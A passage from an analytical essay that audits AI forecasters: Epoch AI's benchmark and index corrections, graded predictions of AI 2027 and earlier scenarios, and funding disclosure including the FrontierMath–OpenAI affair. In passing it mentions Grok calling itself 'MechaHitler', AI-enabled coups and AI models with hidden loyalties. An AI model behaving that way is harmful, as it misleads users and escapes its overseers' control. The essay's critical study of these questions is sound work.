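Under Epoch's formulas, the value recorded for a perfect score can make a large difference. Suppose a model gets everything right on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, the center of Epoch's starting assumptions. That result favors an expected score of 98% over one of 90%. If Epoch recorded it as 99.99% instead of 99.9%, that evidence would be more than 80 times stronger. On ARC-AGI, those two expected scores are about 8 ECI points apart. A model's other results would normally limit the effect on its final ECI, but strong models have more perfect scores, and people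 care most about the top of the ranking.

Epoch publishes the index's code, so this sort of check is much easier than it is for FrontierMath. A statistician reading a draft might also have asked what happens when the cutoff changes, which would have been quick to test.

ECI values also change while the method stays the same. Because the program fits all the data together, Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when nobody has retested that model. Epoch AI may also revisit the two fixed points. By March 2026 it had already made one other change, counting each model's best result across different settings, according to the news site Aigazine. Anyone who quotes an ECI value should therefore give the date they looked it up.

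The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* allows for such changes. It uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has revised its method by then. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the person settling the question may adjust them. That is sensible, but some traders' winnings then depend on a judgment about what counts as the same index.

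### A second measure of computing capacity

Also in November 2026, Epoch changed how it measures the capacity available for inference, which means running AI models after training. Counting calculations per second ignores how fast chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to each other, and either can slow a model down. Epoch's new index accounts for both.

Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year by the new measure, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The second figure isn't wrong as a measure of growth in calculations, but someone who had used it to estimate how many more agents companies could run would have guessed much too low. Epoch put both figures in the headline instead of simply replacing the lower one, so readers can see how much the choice of measure matters.

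### Forethought's second look at the intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth had argued that AI systems able to do all AI research might set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and data faster and faster without needing more chips. In August 2025 Forethought published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper on how fast progress would become and how far it would go before it fizzled out.

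Forethought put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years happening in that time at about 20%. It defined a year of progress as the recent annual gain from software and computing power combined, but assumed that software would now have to supply all of it. If software normally supplies half, as the *AI 2027* timelines model assumed, it would have to improve at more than six times its usual rate to deliver more than three years' progress in one.

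The weakest input was probably the limit on how efficient AI software can become. Davidson interviewed people about how far it might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then asked others to review the results. The paper called these estimates especially speculative. In a later forum discussion, he accepted that it was fair to say the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulation's range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Lukas Finnveden, a Forethought affiliate, had made a similar point. This weakness was public well before any revision.

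On October 5, 2026, fourteen months after the paper, Forethought published a newsletter post, "Humans Are Not Chinchillas", whose subtitle presents it as a return to the original question. Chinchilla was a 2022 language model that Google DeepMind used to show how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on. Judging by the title, the post seems to revise the paper's comparison of human learning with AI training, which affects how much room for improvement is left. The 60% and 20% are best quoted as Forethought's 2025 estimates, and the 2026 post is the better starting point for its current view.

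A new post can explain a revision more fully than an erratum, but people who know only the old paper may never see it. On November 9, five weeks after the second look, the same newsletter published James Tillman's essay on compute extrapolation, which links to the original paper when it mentions AI finding more efficient algorithms. The link doesn't harm Tillman's argument, which needed only the general idea, but it will lead new readers to the older estimate. A dated note at the top of the old paper would take a few minutes to write and could link those readers to the new post.

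### Whether frequent correction is a good sign

The number of corrections a group makes is hard to interpret, because publishing too early and carefully rechecking old work both increase it. A group that never checks its work can go years without issuing a correction.

The first explanation fits the *AI 2027* timelines model fairly well, since its authors blamed a deadline for some of the faults. It fits FrontierMath less well, because experts had vetted the problems and the remaining errors were very hard to see. Waiting another three months would probably not have removed most of them. Epoch's mistake was to trust that vetting too much. Anyone who relied on the estimate of 7% to 10% had reason to think that a model scoring 60% was failing on the mathematics, when some of the missing points came from Epoch's own errors.

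Epoch deserves credit for looking for errors in one of its best-known products and publishing an embarrassing total. On the benchmark's page, it also gives the number of corrected and removed problems and links to version 1, so readers who follow an old citation can find out why the scores no longer match. The ECI methodology page helps such readers less because it describes only the new method.

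Announced corrections can't show how many changes a group made without telling anyone. An outsider could estimate this by randomly sampling old reports from all three groups, comparing archived copies with the current pages, and counting how many altered numbers have a dated note.

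## Forecasts scored against what happened

A reader who can't follow the argument behind a forecast can still see whether it comes true. A track record is therefore a partial substitute for refereeing, and in one way a better check, because a referee only gives an opinion. But it takes years to build, and it is a better test of the forecaster than of any single report.

A fair track record needs predictions that the forecaster wrote down beforehand and can't reword later, in terms clear enough for a stranger to decide whether each one came true. It also needs a comparison, since getting nine out of ten right is unimpressive if simply extending last year's trend would have done as well. And it needs enough separate predictions that luck on one or two doesn't decide the result.

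Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives numbers for particular months, so its authors could check the early part within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, concluded that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the speed in the story. They call this the pace:

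pace = time the story gives for reaching a level ÷ time it really took

If the story has AI reaching some level in month 12 and AI actually reaches it in month 16, the pace is 12/16, or 75%.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading AI company reaches $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value by October. Counting whole months, progress that was predicted to take two months took six, a pace of 33%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the pace as 44%, presumably calculated from slightly different dates. Over such short periods, a few weeks can change the result a lot.

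| Item | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

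METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve published on the website. This item would therefore count as a hit if judged by the model but a clear miss if judged by the published curve.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They put the lower figure in the headline, which is some evidence that they graded their own work fairly.

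Fifteen also overstates the number of independent predictions, because measures of computing power tend to rise and fall together. If *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.3, which is only a guess, the 15 predictions are equivalent to about three independent ones.

Uplift, meaning how much AI tools speed up the software side of AI research, scored worst, at only 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts argued that uplift matters more than anything else in the forecast, because the predicted intelligence explosion depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025. By their later estimate, it had risen about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

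That is a fair explanation of the 17%, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. The story gives levels as well as growth rates, and a company whose AI tools help less than expected will automate its research later. Uplift is also very hard to measure, so a grader could defend quite different numbers. METR's randomized trial found that experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, while Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate of a twofold speedup in coding.

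Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the story's descriptive claims were on schedule, though they admitted that some were already true at publication. They had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals and now put the lead at zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade that without saying which company was ahead. They also weren't sure how to grade a prediction that AI products would have no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, but a footnote excluded incidents that users deliberately provoked, and this one was partly provoked.

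### Later grades and the dates they imply

By July 2026 the authors had raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase came from real events. Lifland thought that by spring company valuations were close to the $1 trillion the story gives for April 2026, whereas he had calculated a 44% pace only a few months earlier.

However, the project had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very slow SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had mostly been on pace. Removing old items makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a track record should keep old misses. The two sets of figures therefore can't show how much AI progress sped up between February and August.

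The project's largest numerical error in August was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it used as a measure. The authors wondered whether they should have chosen a different one. They also admitted that the section on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, looked wrong. Their estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind held up well.

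The authors use the pace mainly to work out new dates for the story. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. The table applies the formula to this takeoff period.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
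| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed the 65% result back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. All these dates assume that events will follow the story's path, but later. The calculation can't show that AI is on a different path until events visibly diverge from the story. For example, if AI were going to stall in 2027 as a very good programming assistant, its pace in 2026 might still have been 75%.

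In August the project also clarified what it is forecasting. Its supplementary material had implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, but the forecasters had hardly considered such delays, and some had assumed there would be none. The project has now edited that material to say that the dates apply if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer but makes the forecasts harder to score. If a company or government slows development, a late arrival will no longer count against the forecasts, and people may disagree about how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

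*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside assessment, graded 53 predictions from the story after one year. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The success rate was therefore 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of the 31 with a definite verdict. The tracker also judged that some dangers were arriving early. The story has an AI with very strong hacking skills in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself.

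### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of existing, were later. Many people misread the title as meaning that the authors expected AGI in 2027.

A forecast's most likely year and its median year differ when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% after that or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50%. This person thinks there is a 74% chance that AGI won't exist by the end of 2027.

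In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) collected their past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
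| January 2024, first draft of the story | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The story was set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the work began, and the authors kept the year after he changed his mind. Lifland's median was never close to it. On November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has pointed out that the original first footnote already said this.

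The note didn't prevent mistaken news stories. In January, Lifland and colleagues complained that *The Guardian* and other outlets had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change in forecast look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. Lifland and colleagues accepted some of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently.

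An EA Forum commenter called the choice of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". One author replied that it was fine as long as the year wasn't an extreme one in their forecast and they were open about it. Setting a story in the most likely year is reasonable. But a title with a year in it is bound to look like a prediction, and most people never open a footnote, so the note should have been there on the first day.

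The distinction also affects how anyone can score the forecast in 2028. With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon model as first published put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 55%, and the corrected version put it at about 30%. If there is none by then, the original will get a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than a coin toss, and the corrected version will get 0.09 (lower is better). If there is one, the original will get 0.20 and the corrected version 0.49. The faulty model would then score better, so this one outcome can't show which model was sound.

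Kokotajlo's median forecast was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away in January 2026. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, and his moved somewhat earlier again during 2026. But a date that keeps moving later never arrives, so critics should score the forecast as it stood on each date rather than the latest version.

### A crowd of 421 forecasters

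A survey by AI Digest, a group that Lifland co-founded, offers some comparison. A crowd answered similar questions about AI progress in 2025 before the year began. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The 421 forecasters came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their forecasts test what people close to the AI safety community expected, but the group is a poor sample of experts in general.

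| Question for the end of 2025 | Known when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
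| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The crowd's forecasts were too high on SWE-bench and public concern, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and almost exactly right on the other two. Revenue was almost twice the forecast. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

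Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% they expected. On revenue, only 58% did.

The forecasters did less well on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to conclude much. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category during the year.

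People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The second group was slightly ahead, but a gap that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). A year of benchmark results gave almost no reason to prefer either group's view of when AI will transform the world. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and also think that tests reveal little about real work.

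The same analysis includes a forecast by Epoch's own staff. In May 2025 the researcher who later wrote up the survey predicted that the best FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The best score was 40.7%. The researcher attributed the error to overreacting to one model, OpenAI's o3, and to trusting the benchmark's difficulty levels too much.

But Epoch has since found that 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers, which this score probably covers, needed correction or removal. Assuming the model would do equally well on the faulty problems and the sound ones, a score of 40.7% would mean it could solve about 71% of such problems if correct solutions were marked wrong on every faulty problem, or about 52% if that happened on only half of them. So the researcher may have judged the model's mathematical ability correctly despite getting the score wrong, and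 the crowd's forecast of the score may have been right partly because of Epoch's errors. A corrected score for the same model would help settle this.

### The essay that made Kokotajlo's name

When *AI 2027* came out, the strongest reason to take it seriously was Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In his Astral Codex Ten post introducing *AI 2027*, Alexander wrote "He got it all right", then listed exceptions.

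The most systematic check is a LessWrong post, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which extracts 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of Kokotajlo's predictions were completely right, and the share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader was justifiably impressed, because Kokotajlo had offered one plausible story and many of his claims were unusual in 2021. For example, he predicted that revenue would repay the cost of training a model within about a year, and he came close on the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024.

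The grading took about an hour and rested mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was already working with Kokotajlo and didn't check them all. The original table also has wrong totals for two columns. The *AI 2027* website links to this evaluation when it claims that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions "held up well".

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo had predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, and it did so in 2022. He had also described models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents that check each other's work. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

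His clearest misses were about society and industry. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds and new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024. He also thought companies would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used exercises in coding, mathematics and web research. He underestimated adoption, expecting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 when, by his account, there were already billions.

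Even careful readers can grade the same prediction differently. Kokotajlo predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The LessWrong grader listed this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as wrong, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

People remember this essay because it turned out well. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021 and each had a 3% chance of looking prophetic by luck, about three would look prophetic now, and nobody would be discussing the other 97. The number of correct details makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, but the essay's success still somewhat overstates its author's skill because readers singled it out after the results were known. *AI 2027* is a cleaner test because it was famous before anyone could know the results. It got the direction of most trends right but predicted somewhat faster change than occurred.

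### An outside scorecard for "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published a similarly bold forecast in June 2024. *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicts enormous spending on computing and a race with China. Two years later, an EA Forum user who had no part in writing it graded eight of its main predictions.

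Three of Aschenbrenner's predictions were on track: AI models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, growth in computing power and better algorithms, and huge investment. He was wrong to expect freely available models to fall behind, as they had stayed within three to six months of the leading models. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a formal American government AGI project were still open, and it was too early to judge the two about superintelligence.

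The grader said in advance what would change a verdict, a practice the AI 2027 team could copy. For instance, the prediction graded "wrong" would return to "open" if free models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. A commenter objected that "wrong" was too harsh, because investors clearly believe the leading companies have an advantage. The grader replied that Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on the stronger claim.

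The grader was an outsider but runs a website that tracks these verdicts, and so gains from the attention. The scorecard also left out AI revenue, which was well behind Aschenbrenner's figure at the time and would have made the tally look worse. Anthropic's Claude did much of the research for the scorecard and most of the analysis for Jamie Harris's earlier evaluation, *How did Leo do* (2026), so the two evaluations may share the same mistakes.

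### Comparing one record with another

Self-graded success rates vary widely. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for 2025, and 33 hits (48%) across all 69 of its graded forecasts. Its authors never edit a forecast's original wording, and they publish a reason for each verdict. The AI skeptic Gary Marcus reported a far higher rate in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counting 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

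This doesn't make Marcus twice as good a forecaster, because several of his predictions were that something difficult would not happen within a year, which is usually true. Another was that AI agents would be unreliable, which leaves much to the grader's judgment. It is harder to predict that something unusual will happen, and when. Success rates are hard to compare unless the forecasters answered the same questions, so the AI Digest survey is more useful than any of these tallies. Before publishing its next scenario, the AI Futures Project could ask a few skeptics for their own numbers, then pay someone outside both camps to grade all the forecasts.

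### From near-term hits to the claims that matter

A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories. In the first, AI improves much as it has in recent years. In the second, which starts in early 2027, it rapidly takes over most office work and then far surpasses people. All the predictions graded so far come from the first story. A forecaster could get all of those right by extending trends and still be completely wrong about the second story.

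Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines would have scored well if a grader had counted its inputs one by one, but its forecast was far off. According to Alexander's later assessment, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came impressively close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the real rate at about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain.

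In *AI 2027*, uplift comes closest to playing that role. It links the two stories, and it has the lowest pace and the weakest data of any item. Lifland expects more evidence before AGI arrives, but he worries that people won't change their minds because the evidence will take care to interpret. Good measurements of uplift during 2027 would therefore be more useful than another dozen correct predictions about revenue or computing power.

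Scoring helps least with Forethought. In 2025 it estimated a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year. Nobody can score that estimate until AI reaches that point. Its work on AI-enabled coups describes dangers and remedies without giving dates, and if no coup happens, the warning may have been mistaken or may have helped prevent one. Moral arguments about the long-run future have no outcome to check.

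Forethought could still make some of its thinking testable. A report on coups could include a few dated forecasts, such as the chance that a major AI company will publish an outside audit for hidden loyalties by the end of 2028. The results wouldn't prove the report's main argument, but over several years they would help readers judge how well Forethought's researchers understand the companies and governments they write about.

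## Funding, affiliations and policy neutrality

Scoring a forecast can take years, but readers can find out much sooner who paid for it and what its authors want. Journals usually require authors to declare their funding and competing interests, and print the declaration with the article. Editors rarely verify these declarations, so authors can omit things, but the editor who decides whether to publish doesn't depend on the author's sponsor. At a self-publishing institute, the people who need the sponsor's next grant also decide whether to publish the work, when to release it and what to title it.

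A sponsor can affect research without asking for a particular answer. Donors tend to support people who already agree with them, so groups with congenial views grow while others never open. Even if every researcher is honest, readers will still see a lopsided selection. Refereeing wouldn't fix this, because referees only see the papers that someone had the money to write. This bias makes disclosure more important for these three groups, which differ a good deal in how much they disclose.

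### Epoch AI's donors, clients and shares

Epoch lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its funding page. The totals below add up each donor's gifts, and combine those from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with those from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program he finances.

| Donor to Epoch AI | Total listed, 2022 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $47,845,707 |
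| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,246,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | No amount given |

Coefficient Giving accounts for almost 96% of the donations with a published amount, and nearly half of its total came in a single grant in October 2026. This is heavy dependence on one donor, but an organization with several years' spending in the bank is freer to displease its donor for a while than one that has to ask for money every year.

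Outsiders can check some entries against funders' records. Open Philanthropy, for example, has a record of the smallest one, a $70,000 grant for improving FrontierMath.

Coefficient Giving also has a reason to want accurate work. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its grants on AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that Epoch's reports were "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for an analysis of AI timelines that informs those grants. If the estimates are wrong, Coefficient Giving may waste its own money. But its view of AI then comes partly from a group it funds, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

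Epoch AI also earns money from clients. It lists work with four AI companies that it writes about: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The listed investors are Sequoia Capital Global Equities and the AI arm of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Its government clients include the EU AI Office, the British technology ministry and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research.

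Epoch gives no amounts for its commissioned projects and consultations, and outsiders can't easily work them out. The 2025 donations with published amounts add up to about $9.96 million. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million that year from donors and collaborators together, which would leave roughly $345,000 for 13 projects and consultations. That averages under $27,000 each, yet Epoch may leave engagements below $30,000 off its list. The two figures probably count large grants in different years. Readers would learn more from a rough percentage of income from AI companies than from the list of names.

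Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will keep "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". That is the right question, but Epoch lists it as one of six considerations and doesn't say what happens if the answer is no. The wording also covers only publishable work, so a company that can't change a public report under this rule can still pay for private advice that competitors and the public never see. Epoch says it prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions for work such as sensitive government projects.

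Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so that it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This reasoning is sensible, but it means Epoch profits when investors become more optimistic about AI, and its estimates of companies' revenue and chip purchases are the kind of information investors read. Epoch describes the shares as part of a diversified portfolio but doesn't give their value or name the companies. Newspapers often forbid financial reporters to hold shares in companies they cover. Epoch could avoid most of the problem by holding a broad index fund instead.

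### Who knew that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI's present openness is partly the result of a scandal over FrontierMath, a mathematics test that AI developers were supposed never to have seen. The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions except for a planned set of 50 that Epoch would hold back.

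Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI presented its new model o3 and highlighted its score on the benchmark. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, put the score at just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Also on December 20, Epoch added a line to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", but did not state there who owned the problems or who could read the answers.

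A contractor who had worked on the dataset complained about the funding in a January 2025 LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or work on them in common online editors, to prevent leaks. The contractor thought most of them believed that the questions and answers would stay entirely private and that only Epoch would run the test. The contractor also believed that some of the paper's named authors did not know OpenAI was paying. The press, too, had the impression that the questions would stay private, and one news article the previous November had explained that they were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

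Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied below the post and called the secrecy a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and hadn't named the lab. He thought Epoch should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

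Epoch AI then published a fuller and more self-critical account. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission only to name the company in public. It asked for permission before the November launch and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Both accounts can be true, since Epoch could say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". But anyone who read only Besiroglu's reply would have blamed the contract for Epoch's silence, which was partly Epoch's choice.

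The held-back problems caused similar confusion. Besiroglu wrote as though they already existed and allowed Epoch to verify a model's abilities independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that his team was still developing them. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test. *bruce's Shortform* includes a dated summary of the affair, with Glazer's correction on January 19 and a public apology from Besiroglu on January 24.

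The remaining safeguard was a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Several commenters told Epoch to get it in writing. A contributing mathematician doubted this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept its word, and people sometimes train on data without noticing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without any training on the problems. Developers try many small variations of a model, and a hard test with an answer key shows them which variations work. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could run this test as often as it liked. Epoch was free to test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions.

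The held-back set deals with only part of this. A model that had memorized answers should do better on the 250 problems OpenAI had in full than on the 50 whose solutions the company never received. But for a model scoring around 25%, the standard error of that gap is about 7 percentage points, so only a gap of 13 points or more would be convincing. The comparison would also miss the use of the test to guide development, because if that made the model truly better at mathematics, its scores on both sets would rise together.

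Reactions differed. Some contributors had probably hoped to build an early warning of dangerous AI, and felt that Epoch had instead sold a useful tool to a company racing to build it. One commenter replied that the benefit of informing the world probably outweighed any acceleration. Another accepted the money and the access but objected to the concealment, on the grounds that it would make people distrust Epoch in future. Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and there is no public evidence that it trained on the problems.

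A funding declaration at the start would have prevented most of the damage. An editor who insisted on one would have made Epoch either name OpenAI or delay publication. Because Epoch published the paper itself, nobody was in a position to object when the first four versions didn't mention OpenAI's funding, which Epoch acknowledged in the fifth.

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It seems to have kept that promise. When it described Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, it stated that OpenAI had commissioned the set and that 20 of the 50 problems were in a private holdout set. Other organizations now pass this information on. For example, Our World in Data notes beside its FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the test and that OpenAI's own models are among those tested. In 2026, Epoch's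 list of work for OpenAI also included a "FrontierMath Data Audit". This is presumably the audit that found errors in two-fifths of the problems, so OpenAI may have paid for the corrections too.

Outsiders still can't read the contracts. One commenter on the contractor's post suggested asking Epoch whether it had any undisclosed funders, and letting it answer yes, no or "can't reply". An institute could publish that question and its answer every year, and even "can't reply" would warn readers to be careful. Another commenter had known Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, for about ten years and was confident that he meant well. Someone replied that good intentions only change how long people take to give in to incentives.

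### The donors behind the other two groups

Forethought tells readers less about its funding. When it launched in March 2025, it had about a year's funding from two wealthy donors it didn't name. A reader asked publicly why it kept their names secret, given that it claimed to value transparency and that conflicts of interest were so common in AI. Nobody seems to have answered. Readers can't tell whether either donor owns a large stake in an AI company, which matters because Forethought recommends how those companies should behave and advises some of their staff. Rich people also have ordinary reasons for giving anonymously, such as avoiding many other requests for money.

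By late 2025, Forethought had enough money to cover its baseline budget of $4.1 million a year until mid-December 2026. It asked for another $3.9 million to fund its $5.1 million expansion plan until June 2027, or $2.4 million to fund only the baseline until then. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to people in their networks.

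Coefficient Giving didn't itself cover the gap. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Good Ventures had confirmed that Forethought didn't fit its preferences. Max Dalton, who leads Forethought, said he couldn't comment on Good Ventures' reasons. He said that because the work is unusual, Forethought mostly has to look for private donors who closely share its outlook. Forethought therefore depends less than Epoch on any one foundation, but it relies on a few people whose views probably resemble its own. The only gift with a public record is the $103,000 recommended in Tallinn's 2025 grant round, about 2.5% of the baseline budget.

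The AI Futures Project received far more from the same round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for it, the largest sum on the published list. Of that, $500,000 depended on matching gifts from other people, and the fund had paid $95,000 in advance. The AI Futures Project announced the remaining $1.44 million on its fundraising page in September 2025, along with $3.05 million from private donors. Those donors, whom it didn't name there, supplied about two-thirds of the money it announced.

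Tallinn relies on twelve evaluators to help decide his grants. Two of those who agreed to be named, Malo Bourgon and Zvi Mowshowitz, had read drafts of *AI 2027*. The fund publishes totals for each panel, so outsiders can't see what either recommended or whether they recused themselves. They knew the project's work better than most because they had read drafts, but people who help with a report are also likely to think well of it.

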